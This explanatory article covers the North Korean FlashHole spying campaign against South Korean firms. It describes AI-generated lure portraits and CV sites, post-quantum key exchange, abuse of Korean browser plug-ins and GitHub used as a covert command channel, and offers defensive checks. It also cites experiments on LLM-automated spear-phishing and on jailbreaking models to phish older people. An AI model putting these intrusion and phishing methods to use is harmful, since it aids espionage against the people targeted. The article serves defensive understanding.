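# North Korean hackers' use of AI and post-quantum encryption: Operation FlashHole and related campaigns

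## The October 2026 report and the hackers it describes

Operation FlashHole is a computer-spying campaign against South Korean companies. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, made it public on 21 October 2026 in a technical report, *Dissecting Operation FlashHole, a complex attack by Lazarus* (2026). Kaspersky attributes the campaign to Lazarus, a name that security companies give to a cluster of hacking activity they trace to the North Korean state. Gibson (2026), in *Lazarus rises again with new threat campaign*, reports that Kaspersky counted at least three victims, in construction, software and wired communications equipment manufacturing, and believes the attackers' ultimate goal was espionage. Antipov (2026), in *GitHub стал командным центром. Касперский раскрыл новую операцию северокорейских хакеров*, a Russian summary of the technical report, adds that the researchers think the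 real number of victims may be well above three.

North Korean hackers routinely spy on South Korean firms, and the press took more interest in the methods than in the spying itself. The attackers appear to have used AI to prepare fake CV and portfolio websites, and one of their programs used ML-KEM-1024, an encryption standard designed to withstand future quantum computers. *Security experts warn North Korean hackers aren't just using AI* (Amir, 2026), published by the technology site TechRadar on 30 October, mentioned both in its headline and carried the subheading "But it won't hide the malware itself". Europa Press' *El actor de amenazas Lazarus protege su nueva operación maliciosa* (2026) ended with Kaspersky's remark that the group seems to have adopted this kind of encryption faster than many legitimate security products.

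The evidence for post-quantum encryption is stronger than the evidence for the use of AI. Kaspersky's researchers found the encryption method in the malware itself but inferred the use of AI from the look of a photograph and some web pages. The many news stories do not independently confirm these findings. CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» обнаружила новую кампанию кибершпионажа Lazarus* (2026) carried the company's announcement in Russian, Gibson carried it in English, and most other accounts are based on the same investigation.

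| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Earliest trace that Kaspersky has found of post-quantum encryption in Lazarus malware |
| November 2024 to February 2025 | Operation SyncHole, an earlier Lazarus campaign in South Korea |
| April 2025 | Kaspersky publishes its findings on SyncHole |
| July 2025 | Earliest known FlashHole activity |
| September 2025 | The attackers create the GitHub account behind one of the fake CVs |
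| August 2026 | First press reports of post-quantum encryption in a Lazarus attack |
| 21 October 2026 | Kaspersky discloses FlashHole |

The post-quantum component is thus about ten months older than the campaign that made it famous. It had also reached the news before October. Mascellino (2026) reported on 12 August, in *Lazarus Used Post-Quantum Key Exchange to Deliver Zero-Day*, that Lazarus had used post-quantum encryption to protect the delivery of an attack on Windows. The attack exploited a zero-day, a software flaw for which the maker has not yet issued a fix.

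### The vocabulary of an intrusion

Attacks of this kind often begin with a deceptive message. Ordinary phishing sends the same message to thousands of addresses, while spear-phishing uses one written for a chosen person or organisation. In FlashHole, the hackers emailed each target a link to a website made for that target. One site showed the CV of a supposed senior developer of network equipment, and another showed the portfolio of an interior designer.

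If the bait works, the attackers' code runs on the victim's computer, usually arriving in stages. A loader is malware whose main job is to fetch and start other malware. Attackers send it first because a defender who catches it learns little about the tools that were to follow. It also lets the attackers inspect the computer before they risk more valuable malware on it. In FlashHole, the loader is LPEClient, which Lazarus has used for years. It collects details about the computer and its security software, reports them, and then brings in further malware.

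A backdoor is malware that lets an attacker run commands on an infected computer. The attacker can use it to copy files, stop programs or install new tools, and can return later to do so again. Spies need this continued access because the documents they want may not exist yet when they first break in.

The infected machine also gets its instructions from a command server and sends back what it has gathered. This server may be a computer the attackers rent, a legitimate website they have broken into, or an account with an online service. The malware normally opens the connection from inside the company's network, because firewalls restrict incoming traffic more than outgoing traffic. For part of this work, FlashHole's operators used GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. A connection to GitHub from a software company's office would not look unusual. The post-quantum encryption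 was used on another such connection, over which LPEClient received its next pieces of malware.

### Who Lazarus is

According to Lexfo's *The Lazarus Constellation* (2023), the security company Novetta clearly identified and named the Lazarus Group in 2016 in *Operation Blockbuster*, a report that started from the malware used against Sony Pictures Entertainment. Analysts then went back through older incidents and attributed many of them to the same hackers. Lexfo traces the group's activity to 2007. MITRE ATT&CK's *Lazarus Group*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking groups run by an American non-profit, lists the group as active since at least 2009. The dates differ because analysts have to judge which attacks belong together, and they can reach different conclusions.

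The attacks attributed to the group are varied. Check Point Research, which also calls it Hidden Cobra, lists the Sony attack, the robbery of Bangladesh's central bank and thefts from at least five cryptocurrency exchanges. The group is probably several teams working for one government, though a single team could in principle carry out sabotage, bank robbery and industrial espionage.

Most of North Korea's hacking groups sit under its main military intelligence service, the General Reconnaissance and Information Bureau (GRIB), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea’s Lazarus Operates Through Six Distinct Cyber Clusters*. The service was called the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB) until 2026, and most older reports use that name. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hacking machine is bigger than Lazarus* (2026) adds that the state formed the bureau in 2009 from several older intelligence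 bodies, and that it answers directly to Kim Jong-un, bypassing the army's chain of command. A separate agency, the NIA (formerly the Ministry of State Security), runs its own hacking operations.

Analysts have tried to place Lazarus on this chart. Mandiant, a security company now part of Google Cloud, once described Lab 110, a unit in the bureau's foreign-intelligence branch, as the focal point of a "Lazarus Group Umbrella" that covered at least three sets of hackers. Even in that account, which is about as specific as public ones get, Lazarus was a name for several teams. A 2023 assessment from Google Cloud found the teams harder to tell apart than before, because they had increasingly shared tools and targets since the 2020 pandemic.

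The most recent attempt is *Beyond Lazarus*, which the French security company Sekoia wrote with Kudelski Security of Switzerland and published on 7 September 2026, six weeks before the FlashHole disclosure. *Beyond Lazarus* divides the former Lazarus umbrella into six clusters: TEMP.Hermit, Citrine Sleet, CryptoCore, Jade Sleet, Moonstone Sleet and Famous Chollima. It dates the split to between 2018 and 2023, when the number of North Korean operators grew and their work specialised into espionage and earning money. In Famous Chollima, which is hardly a hacking group in the usual sense, North Koreans and foreigners they recruit take remote technical jobs under false identities and send home the wages, along with whatever access the jobs give them.

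Sekoia and Kudelski also think the leadership constantly reorganises its hacking units on purpose, so that the agencies compete for Kim's favour and none builds up power of its own. As a side effect, foreign governments struggle to tell which office to put under sanctions. There is better evidence for the reorganisations than for this motive. IntelFusions remarked that the agencies' structure is harder to see from outside than the activity of the hackers, who leave behind malware and internet addresses that investigators can compare.

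Kimsuky, the other North Korean group often in the news, is not one of the six. Sekoia and Kudelski treat it as a separate "mega cluster" with branches that other companies already track individually. It mainly collects political intelligence, typically by posing as a journalist or scholar and writing to people who work on Korean affairs. Citrine Sleet, CryptoCore and Jade Sleet, which come from within the old Lazarus umbrella, target cryptocurrency exchanges and their employees to steal money. FlashHole's known victims fit neither pattern well. A construction firm and a maker of wired-communication equipment hold little cryptocurrency and no diplomatic correspondence, but they do have designs, customer lists and connections into other companies' networks.

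An attack's motive is still weak evidence of which group carried it out. According to Sekoia, nearly all of the six clusters raise money, some as their main task and others to fund their spying. Moonstone Sleet has used both its own ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and ransomware rented from a criminal service. Andariel, one of the groups on Mandiant's older map, has done the same.

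Each security company has its own names for hacker groups because each has its own evidence, which comes from its customers' computers and the incidents it is hired to investigate. It groups attacks that look alike, decides for itself how similar they must be, and names the group in its own style. In the list of six, "Sleet" is Microsoft's word for North Korean groups, "Chollima", a winged horse of Korean legend, is used by the American company CrowdStrike, and TEMP.Hermit comes from Mandiant. The names do not correspond one to one, since what one company treats as a single group another may have split in two. In 2017, according to the encyclopedia article *Lazarus Group*, Kaspersky described Lazarus as concentrating on spying and infiltration, and gave the separate name Bluenoroff to a sub-group that specialised in financial attacks.

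Kaspersky attributes FlashHole to Lazarus with medium-high confidence, based on the campaign's tools, methods and choice of targets. However, MITRE ATT&CK notes that North Korea's units often share staff, infrastructure, malware and working habits, so a familiar tool is better evidence of North Korean involvement than of any particular unit's. The attribution is therefore best read as linking FlashHole to a body of North Korean activity with a common toolkit.

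### Dream Job and SyncHole

Kaspersky connects FlashHole to two earlier bodies of Lazarus activity. One is Operation Dream Job, a long-running series of attacks that use job offers or job applications as bait. ClearSky, an Israeli security company, popularised the name in 2020, when it described attackers who posed as recruiters for large defence and aerospace firms. The typical victim heard from a flattering stranger on a professional network, talked for a while about a well-paid job, and then opened a file that supposedly described it. The method suits spies because people considering a new job expect documents from strangers and have good reason not to tell their employer's security staff about the conversation.

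In FlashHole, the attackers reversed the roles by posing as job seekers and sending their targets a CV or portfolio. Kaspersky nevertheless regards the fake CV as consistent with Dream Job. Fadda (2026) writes in *FlashHole* that three of the campaign's main components had already appeared in Dream Job attacks in 2022 and 2023, and concludes that Lazarus prefers to update its tools rather than replace them. The attack that Mascellino reported in August 2026 was also part of the series.

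The more closely related campaign is Operation SyncHole, which Kaspersky (2025) announced in April 2025. It hit at least six South Korean organisations in software, IT, finance, semiconductors and telecommunications, and the news site CyberInsider dates the attacks to between November 2024 and February 2025. The attackers first broke into popular South Korean online media sites. They then filtered the visitors and redirected the few who interested them to a site they controlled. Security researchers call this a watering-hole attack.

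From there, the attackers appear to have infected computers through a flaw in Cross EX, a South Korean program that helps security tools work in different web browsers. Once inside a network, they used a known flaw in Innorix Agent, a South Korean file-transfer tool, to spread to other computers. While studying that attack, Kaspersky found another flaw in Innorix Agent, which nobody seemed to have exploited yet, and reported it to the maker and to South Korea's internet security agency. Fixes for both products followed.

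The campaign stood out because it paired watering holes with flaws in software specific to one country, according to SecurityWeek's *South Korean Companies Targeted by Lazarus via Watering Hole Attacks, Zero-Days*. Igor Kuznetsov, who directs Kaspersky's research team, said browser helper programs are easier targets than a modern browser because they often run with high privileges, stay in memory and interact closely with the browser. They are also widespread in South Korea, where banks and government websites have long required users to install them.

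Kaspersky describes FlashHole as a new wave of attacks linked to SyncHole. Both used LPEClient and appear to have exploited South Korean browser-security software. Kaspersky published its account of SyncHole in April 2025, not in January 2026 as Fadda states, and the first traces of FlashHole date from July 2025. If the same operators ran both campaigns, exposure and software fixes delayed them by about three months at most. The FlashHole attackers built their own websites, each meant for a particular target, and emailed the links, whereas SyncHole used hijacked news sites that anyone might visit.

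## AI in the fake CVs and portfolio websites

The FlashHole attackers hosted the websites of both invented job seekers, the network developer and the interior designer, on GitHub Pages, a free service that publishes files from a GitHub account as a website. Both occupations suit the known victims' industries. A maker of wired communications equipment or a software company might well hire a network developer, and construction firms need interior designers. Kaspersky has described the victims only by industry, so matching a site to a company is guesswork, but the guess is consistent with Kaspersky's finding that the attackers prepared the pages for individual targets.

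The emails linked to these sites instead of carrying a file, so the company's mail scanner had no attachment to inspect, and the attackers could change or delete the page after sending the message. The sites were also hosted on GitHub Pages, a well-known service. A filter that blocks newly registered web addresses would probably have let the links through, and an employee trained to check the address before clicking would have seen a familiar name. GitHub Pages is a natural place for a developer's CV but a more unusual one for an interior designer's portfolio.

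The attackers also used the GitHub account behind the developer's CV to control infected computers, which is stronger evidence of a link between the CV and the malware than the CV's job theme. They created the account in September 2025, two months after the earliest known FlashHole activity, so the first attacks must have used different bait or another method of gaining access.

### What the researchers saw and what they concluded

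| Item | Observation | Conclusion | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait in the developer's CV | No metadata; slightly unnatural features | AI generated the picture | A stolen or heavily retouched photograph |
| Interior designer's portfolio | Odd details and random company names | AI probably helped to produce it | A website template with filler text |
| Preparation of the pages | Content that suited a particular target | The attackers generated a draft and then reworked it by hand | People wrote the pages or adapted a template without AI |

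Kaspersky is more certain about the portrait than about the websites. In its English statement, as reported by Gibson, it calls the photograph AI-generated without qualification, then says the researchers "believe" the attackers also used AI to tailor the sites. The Quantum Space's *Lazarus Hackers Are Already Using Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) kept that distinction. The Russian announcement in CNews refers more cautiously to signs that the attackers used AI. By late November, the hedging had largely gone. Semana's *Falsos perfiles laborales e imágenes creadas con IA* (2026) described AI-generated photographs, in the plural, as an established part of the campaign, though the firmer wording does not reflect new evidence.

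The accounts also differ on who tailored the sites. In Gibson's account, AI fitted them to their targets. According to Antipov, Kaspersky thinks the attackers created a draft and adapted it manually. Both could be true, since an operator can ask a language model for a network developer's CV and then edit it to suit one company. The manual step is the hardest part to confirm from outside, because a finished web page does not normally record who wrote which sentence, and a careful prompt can produce the same text as manual editing.

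The random company names are a reasonable clue to AI use, because language models readily invent employers and clients when a prompt supplies none. However, strange filler can also come from templates, which is a simpler explanation. Nisos, an American investigations company, found North Korean IT workers building websites for false identities from templates stored on GitHub, with reused CV text and fake addresses. An investigator can test this explanation by searching for the page's distinctive phrases. If they appear word for word in a public template, AI isn't needed to explain them. Invented projects that suit the supposed designer's trade but appear nowhere else would point more towards a language model.

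Kaspersky reportedly found AI use only in the photograph and the web pages. Neither Gibson nor Antipov mentions AI being used to write the malware or running inside it. Sojun Ryu, a senior security researcher at Kaspersky, said the group was bringing AI into its "long-established playbook", but he drew on earlier investigations as well as FlashHole. The programmers may still have used an AI coding assistant, which doesn't always leave recognisable traces in finished software.

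### What missing metadata is worth

The portrait in the CV had no EXIF metadata, which cameras and phones usually write into each photograph to record the device, the exposure settings, the time and sometimes the location. Its absence is consistent with an AI-generated picture, since no camera was involved. But most pictures on the web also lack this metadata, because social networks and image-editing programs often remove it to save space or protect privacy.

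A worked example with illustrative numbers shows how little the gap proves. Suppose that 95% of generated images and 80% of genuine web photographs lack metadata, and that an investigator begins with a 50% suspicion that a portrait is generated. Among 100 generated and 100 genuine portraits, 95 and 80 respectively would have no metadata. The probability that a portrait without metadata is generated is therefore:

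95 / (95 + 80) ≈ 54%

The suspicion has risen by only four percentage points. The strength of a clue depends on the ratio of its rate in generated pictures to its rate in genuine ones, here 95/80, or about 1.2. A clue that is almost as common in genuine pictures as in generated ones is weak evidence, however common it is in the generated ones.

In FlashHole, the missing metadata may be even weaker evidence of AI. The researchers already knew that the job seeker was fake, so if the face wasn't generated, it was probably a photograph stolen from a real person. Stolen photographs tend to come from social networks and company websites, where the metadata is often already missing. If 95% of stolen portraits also lacked metadata, the ratio would be exactly 1 and the investigator's suspicion would stay at 50%.

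### Stronger clues

The unnatural features that Fadda mentions are stronger evidence than missing metadata if they are rare in genuine photographs. Investigators look for mismatched earrings, spectacles that merge into skin, garbled lettering in the background, or reflections that differ between the eyes. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of generated portraits and 3% of genuine ones show such a flaw. The flaw is then ten times as common in generated portraits, and finding it would raise the suspicion from 54% to about 92%. This calculation treats the flaw and the missing metadata as independent clues.

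Both rates are moving in the attackers' favour, because newer generators make fewer visible mistakes while phone cameras and beauty filters make genuine faces look artificially smooth. If the flaw appeared in 10% of generated portraits and 5% of genuine ones, the same 54% would rise only to about 70%. The strength of this evidence therefore depends largely on which features looked unnatural, and "slightly unnatural" does not suggest a glaring error.

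A label from the image generator is better evidence. OpenAI attaches a signed record of origin to images made with ChatGPT, and Google embeds an invisible watermark called SynthID in the pixels of images from its models. A valid label of either type is close to proof that the company's AI made or altered the picture. A missing label means little, because a screenshot discards the signed record and people can run freely available generators that add no label.

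Investigators can also run a reverse image search to look for other copies of the portrait online. An earlier copy under another person's name would show that the attackers had stolen it. If the search finds nothing, the face is somewhat more likely to be AI-generated, although many private photographs never appear in search engines.

Other North Korean hackers' use of AI gives some reason to start from a suspicion higher than 50%. Genians, a South Korean security company, discovered a spear-phishing attack by Kimsuky on 17 July 2025, the same month as the first traces of FlashHole. According to its report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, the attackers impersonated a South Korean defence agency that issued identity cards. They had used ChatGPT to make a sample image of a civil servant's card. Genians was able to identify the image generator,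 whereas accounts of FlashHole do not identify one for the portrait. Even so, the behaviour Kaspersky attributes to Lazarus would not have been unusual for North Korean hackers in 2025.

### How reliable are the detectors?

Automatic detectors are programs trained to separate generated images from genuine ones. Their accuracy depends heavily on whether the images resemble their training data. Chandra, Murtfeldt, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, using fake and genuine material that had circulated online in 2024, including 1,975 images. They scored each detector on how well it ranked fakes above genuine items, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 equivalent to guessing. Openly available image detectors scored 45% lower than on older test collections, a drop large enough to reduce a nearly perfect detector almost to guessing. Commercial detectors did better but did not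 match human forensic analysts.

Ordinary viewers are not much of a safeguard either. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman, Torres Vega et al., 2025) analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz. The players judged 62% of the images correctly, against about 50% for guessing. They did best on human portraits, which is mildly encouraging for recruiters checking CV photos. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, reported that the company's own detector was right more than 95% of the time. The test on circulating images is the better guide to how well detectors do on a picture from an unknown generator that someone has since cropped, compressed or edited.

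Even a detector that is 95% accurate would flag many genuine portraits if recruiters used it to screen applicants. If 10 of 1,000 applicants had generated portraits, and the detector correctly classified 95% of both generated and genuine pictures, it would flag nine or ten of the generated portraits and about 50 genuine ones. Only about one in six flagged applicants would have a generated portrait, and some of those would be honest people who had used an AI service to make a flattering headshot. A detector is more useful to an investigator who already has other reasons to suspect a site, as Kaspersky did.

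### Experiments on AI-written spear-phishing

FlashHole's success rate is unknown because nobody outside the group knows how many emails it sent. Controlled experiments give a better idea of what AI adds to a deceptive message. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen, Kao and colleagues (2024) divided 101 participants into four groups and counted how many clicked a link in the email they received.

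| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing, as a control | 12% |
| Personalised by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written entirely by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with a human checking and correcting | 56% |

The software searched the web for information about each person, built a profile and wrote an email based on it. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The increase from 12% to 54% reflects the effect of personalising a message, which human experts did just as well. AI instead reduced the work per target, from about half an hour for an expert doing the research and writing to about three minutes for a person correcting the AI's output.

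Each group had only about 25 people, so a click rate of 54% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The experiment shows that AI-written emails can work about as well as those written by experts, but it could easily have missed a moderate difference between them. The participants were also study volunteers, not employees at work behind a company's mail filters.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports a much lower rate from a later trial, in which 11% of 108 older volunteers fell for AI-written phishing emails. Those emails were written to appeal to older people in general, whereas the 2024 experiment tailored each message to one person's interests and work. FlashHole's lures were closer to the 2024 design, though the click rates from that experiment do not transfer directly to South Korean companies.

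In FlashHole, opening the page was probably enough to start the infection, so clicks are a better measure of harm than they are for the many phishing attacks that fail unless the victim also types in a password.

### What the attackers gained

AI saves little time on emails in a campaign with few targets. At the speeds in the 2024 experiment, preparing messages for 50 people would take about 25 hours by hand and two and a half hours with AI. A state hacking group that maintains several families of malware can spare the extra days. AI probably saved more work on the websites, which need a career history, project descriptions and a portrait.

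AI probably improves Lazarus's bait most when the hackers are imitating a profession they don't know. The group had years of practice with job-themed bait before language models became widely available, and the experiment gives no reason to think that AI would make a skilled writer's emails much more persuasive. But a hacker who can probably write a passable CV for a network developer unaided may know very little about interior design. With AI, the same team can imitate many professions and so approach companies it would previously have struggled to interest.

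The odd details in the portfolio show that the attackers did not always check the results closely. They may not have needed to if the page only had to pass a quick look. Language models have improved a great deal since the 2024 experiment, so strange wording will probably become a less common warning sign.

### Checks that still work

Good grammar, a personal greeting and a realistic portrait are now weak evidence that an applicant exists. Training employees to spot malicious messages also has limits. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian, Luo and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. The failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower among trained employees than among untrained ones. The subject of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% clicked on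 a message about updating an Outlook password, but about 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. A promising CV has a similar advantage because it is relevant to a manager with a vacancy.

Checks on the applicant's identity are more reliable than checks on the writing. A recruiter can call a former employer, using a number found independently of the email, or look up the companies in a business register. Random company names would probably fail that test. A real senior developer will usually have former colleagues who can confirm the work, while an invented one would have to fabricate them.

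Visiting the website may itself infect the computer, so an employee who receives an unexpected link to a portfolio should leave it unopened and pass the message to the security team, which can view the page on an isolated machine. Companies can reduce the temptation to open such links by accepting applications only through their own recruitment system and asking for plain text or a standard document, which staff then open in a restricted viewer. A strong password or a second login code would not have helped, because the attackers were not trying to make the visitor log in.

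Automated screening of the message can also help. In the 2024 experiment, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected well over 90% of the phishing emails, including some that people had thought harmless, with few false alarms. But a short, polite note with a link to a CV contains little for a filter to detect, so screening cannot replace the call to a former employer. Anyone who has already opened a suspicious portfolio should report it even if the page looked normal, because FlashHole's malware ran mainly in the computer's memory and left few signs a visitor would notice.

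## From a website visit to a spying tool: infection, control and attribution

A web page normally cannot install a program on someone's computer just because they visit it. Browsers run a page's code in a sandbox, which blocks access to the computer's files and other programs, and breaking out of it takes a rare kind of flaw. The FlashHole attackers probably got around the sandbox through INISAFE CrossWeb EX V3, a program from the South Korean company Initech that was already on the victims' computers and accepted requests from web pages. People use it to log in to banks, public services and online shops with a digital certificate, and to sign documents electronically.

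### Why South Koreans have this software

*Too Much of a Good Thing*, by Yun, Jeong and colleagues, traces such programs to 1997, when South Korea began to put government services online and required regulated digital signatures for internet banking. Browsers then lacked the necessary security functions, so banks supplied their own as plug-ins. *Exploiting Trust*, a 2025 talk by the South Korean security specialists Lyu, Kim and Jang, adds that American limits on exporting encryption pushed the country towards ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that let web pages work directly with Windows programs. Antivirus plug-ins soon became standard too, as did plug-ins meant to stop malware from recording what a user types.

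Microsoft began to phase out ActiveX in 2015, but the banks and their suppliers kept the basic design. The newer plug-ins install a small web server on the user's computer. When the user opens a bank's website, a script on the page tries to contact this server and, if it gets no reply, sends the user to a download page. Once the plug-in is running, the page can use it to read files or access other parts of the system that the browser would otherwise block. The plug-in starts with the computer and keeps running, even while the user visits unrelated websites.

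The law no longer requires these programs, though many banks do. Of the 17 leading banks that Yun and colleagues checked, 13 told customers that installation was mandatory, although two of those still let people log in without it. In their survey of 400 people, 97% had installed such software for banking and 59% did not understand what it did. The researchers also examined 48 people's computers and found an average of nine of these programs on each, many of them versions from 2022 or earlier.

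An attacker can exploit the way the plug-in decides which pages to trust. The plug-in can check which website a request comes from, but many of the programs in the study lacked even basic checks. A good check can also fail if the attacker takes over the part of the browser that processes web pages, because the plug-in relies on that part to report the website's address correctly. With a vulnerable plug-in on the computer, the attacker may not need a flaw that breaks the sandbox. Such flaws are far rarer than those that allow a takeover of the page-processing part, with 5 against 196 in a count for 2022 cited in the study.

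Yun and colleagues found 19 vulnerabilities, some of which would have let an attacker run code on a user's computer. In one case, a malicious website could capture a user's typing through the plug-in meant to protect it. The makers have fixed all 19. The researchers disguised the product names, so the study doesn't show whether CrossWeb EX was among the vulnerable programs.

According to Lyu and colleagues, these plug-ins often have no automatic update system, so a vulnerable copy can stay on a computer long after the maker has released a fix. A flaw in such a program is useful to a group that attacks South Korea year after year, though it would be nearly useless against companies in most other countries.

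### An earlier flaw in CrossWeb EX

North Korean hackers had used CrossWeb EX before. In late 2022, they exploited an outdated version to hack more than 210 computers at about 60 institutions, including government bodies, defence companies and biotechnology firms, according to a March 2023 announcement by South Korea's National Intelligence Service. Asia Business Daily's *Software Breached by North Korean Hacking... 'Gongdong Injeungseo' Inisafe (Comprehensive)* reported that the agency estimated the program was installed on more than 10 million computers. Yun and colleagues give 10 million as the number of computers compromised, but the agency's figure is for installations.

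*Initech Product (INISAFE CrossWEB) Security Update Recommendation*, an advisory from the large South Korean security company AhnLab, attributes this kind of abuse to Lazarus. The attackers ran their code inside CrossWeb EX's process and used it to download more malware. AhnLab told users to uninstall the vulnerable program and install version 3.3.2.41. But the advisory lists that version as affected too, presumably by mistake, so installing Initech's newest release is safer.

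Kaspersky has also pointed to an earlier advisory that confirmed a flaw in the software, but Gibson's account of its statement doesn't identify which one. If FlashHole used the flaw from 2022, the victims were still running old copies more than two years after the fix, which is plausible given how many outdated plug-ins Yun and colleagues found. If the attackers used a new flaw, version 3.3.2.41 would not have stopped them. Kaspersky refers only to a "potential vulnerability", which leaves both explanations open.

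Lyu and colleagues list a break-in at Initech in 2016. Kaspersky has warned that hackers who steal a South Korean program's source code may keep finding new flaws in it for years. Hackers could find a new CrossWeb EX flaw this way, but no public evidence connects the 2016 break-in with FlashHole.

### What probably happened when the page opened

The exact trigger is not established. According to Antipov, Kaspersky judges with medium-to-high confidence that visiting the prepared page started the infection through CrossWeb EX. Investigators often have to infer this step because they usually arrive after the attack, when the attackers may have changed or removed the page.

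Kaspersky's 2025 report on the earlier campaign, *Operation SyncHole*, describes evidence that can support such an inference. The researchers did not learn exactly how the attackers had exploited Cross EX, the plug-in involved. But the infected computers had its latest version, the malware started from the Cross EX process in the same sequence at every victim, and the infections occurred within four months. A shared flaw in Cross EX explains that pattern better than unrelated break-ins would.

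Fadda gives a more specific account of FlashHole, in which the fake CV and portfolio pages loaded a malicious script disguised as jQuery, a code library that many websites use. The method is plausible, but Fadda wrongly says in the same passage that SyncHole used fake sites on GitHub Pages. SyncHole began on hijacked news sites, and the attackers' own sites in that campaign looked like hastily made car-rental sites built from public templates.

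CrossWeb EX and Cross EX are easy to confuse, but they are different products from different companies. Updating one does not protect against flaws in the other.

| Program | Maker and purpose | Role in the attacks | Version with the published fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| INISAFE CrossWeb EX V3 | Initech; certificate logins and electronic signatures | Probable way in for FlashHole | 3.3.2.41, for the earlier flaw |
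| Cross EX | Inniline; helps security software work in different browsers | Probable way in for SyncHole | 1.0.2.17 |
| Innorix Agent | Innorix; file transfer | Spread SyncHole malware inside a network | 9.2.18.539 |

The Cross EX version comes from AhnLab's *HancomWith, LaonSecure, and Innyline Products Security Update Recommendations*, and the Innorix version from AhnLab's *Innolix Product Security Update Advisory*. Cross EX is packaged with TouchEn nxKey, an anti-keylogging program, so one installation updates both.

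South Korean defenders have started removing vulnerable plug-ins instead of waiting for users to update them. Lyu and colleagues describe a 2023 effort with antivirus companies to remove the MagicLine4NX plug-in, and a broader removal service, C-Clean, that started as a pilot in 2025. A company can do the same by listing the plug-ins on each of its computers and deleting those that nobody needs. If the accounts department needs them for banking, it can keep them on a separate machine that staff never use to open links from strangers.

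### Six programs, one after another

Once inside, the attackers started six components in stages. The table follows the order that Antipov gives.

| Component | What it does | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| TechHub | Connects the infected computer to the attackers through GitHub | Dream Job attacks in 2022 and 2023 |
| TouchHub | Runs commands and installs more malware | None known |
| TouchShift | Unpacks and starts other malware | Dream Job attacks in 2022 and 2023 |
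| ClientHub | Runs commands and installs more malware; one version takes its orders through Dropbox | None known |
| LPEClient | Profiles the computer and its defences, then fetches the next programs | Several Lazarus campaigns, including SyncHole |
| Cubridge | Loads tools, handles files and processes, and runs the attackers' code | Dream Job attacks in 2022 and 2023 |

Only TouchHub and ClientHub were new to researchers. The description of TouchShift follows Mandiant, which analysed it in 2023.

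Several of these tools overlap in what they do, so the attackers can lose one and carry on with another. During SyncHole, Kaspersky acted quickly after finding a backdoor called ThreatNeedle at the first victim, and the attackers used a different backdoor, SIGNBT, in the attacks that followed. Kaspersky also found that Lazarus had been making its malware lighter and dividing it into separate modules. This design lets the attackers replace an exposed part without rewriting the rest, and they don't have to send their best tools to every computer.

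LPEClient helps them decide which computers to use those tools on. The updated version, which has the post-quantum encryption, also records Windows' own protections and tries to disable a monitoring hook, which is code that security software inserts into Windows to observe other programs. A lack of alerts from an infected computer is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened.

### Why the malware stayed in memory

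The main components ran in the computer's memory, and the attackers wrote as little as possible to the disk. Antivirus software has traditionally looked for malicious files, and investigators often begin by searching a copy of the disk, including its deleted files. A program that exists only in memory leaves no such file. It also disappears when the computer shuts down, so an employee who switches off a suspicious machine may destroy the best copy of the malware. Leaving the machine on but disconnecting it from the network gives the security team a chance to save the contents of its memory.

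For long-term spying, the attackers needed malware that would survive a restart, so they used DLL side-loading. In this technique, a legitimate Windows program loads a malicious library file in place of the intended one. This leaves at least one file on the disk for investigators to find. The program that loads it may carry a valid signature, so investigators also need to check the files around it.

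Security software can also record which program started which. In SyncHole, Kaspersky found malware running inside a genuine Windows program that the Cross EX process had started. A banking plug-in has little reason to start unrelated Windows programs, so a company can set an alert for this behaviour without knowing anything about the malware. These records are most useful if the computer sends them to a central server immediately, before an intruder can delete them.

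### GitHub as a message board

According to Antipov, TechHub communicated with its operators through a private GitHub repository, a project folder that only authorised accounts can open, instead of its own command server. It connected through GitHub's programming interface, which developers use to automate routine work. Each infected computer had its own identifier. TechHub created an entry in the repository's task list, where developers normally record bugs and planned work, and exchanged encryption keys with the operators. It then sent details of the computer and waited for commands.

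The repository worked like a message board with a separate thread for each victim. The operators and the infected computer both connected to GitHub, so they never had to connect to each other directly. The victim's firewall recorded an encrypted connection to GitHub, a well-known American service, and tracing that connection would not lead an investigator to a server the attackers controlled.

Kaspersky found at least three main repositories for controlling TechHub and one in reserve. The attackers made the repositories look like normal projects and probably registered the accounts through hijacked mailboxes, so an account's email address may belong to another victim. The attackers had used GitHub for control since at least July 2025, but the account behind the developer's CV dates from September, so they must have had at least one other account.

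One version of ClientHub could receive commands through Dropbox, the file-storage service, and some of the malware contacted legitimate websites that the attackers had hacked. Most of Lazarus's command servers in SyncHole had also been hacked South Korean sites. For LPEClient, however, the attackers had probably rented a server, which Kaspersky took as a sign that they wanted full control over an important tool. Using several channels helps the attackers keep control of their malware if the owner of a hacked website repairs it or GitHub closes an account.

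Kimsuky, the other well-known North Korean group, uses the same method as Lazarus. Genians' *Kimsuky’s Operation GitPower Targeting Ukraine Behind the Front Lines of Russia’s War* describes the group using GitHub and its competitor GitLab both to deliver malware and to control it.

### What a company or GitHub can block

A construction firm with no programmers could easily block GitHub's programming interface on most of its computers. A software company can't, because its developers need GitHub all day, but it can check which program on a computer is making the connection. It is normal for a browser or coding tool to contact GitHub, but a little-known Windows program that does so every few minutes, including at night, is worth investigating. The same check works for Dropbox.

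Some companies decrypt and inspect their employees' web traffic. This could reveal which repository a computer is using, so the company could allow its own projects and block the rest. But inspection is expensive and intrusive, and would not necessarily reveal the commands, because TechHub exchanged its own keys with the operators.

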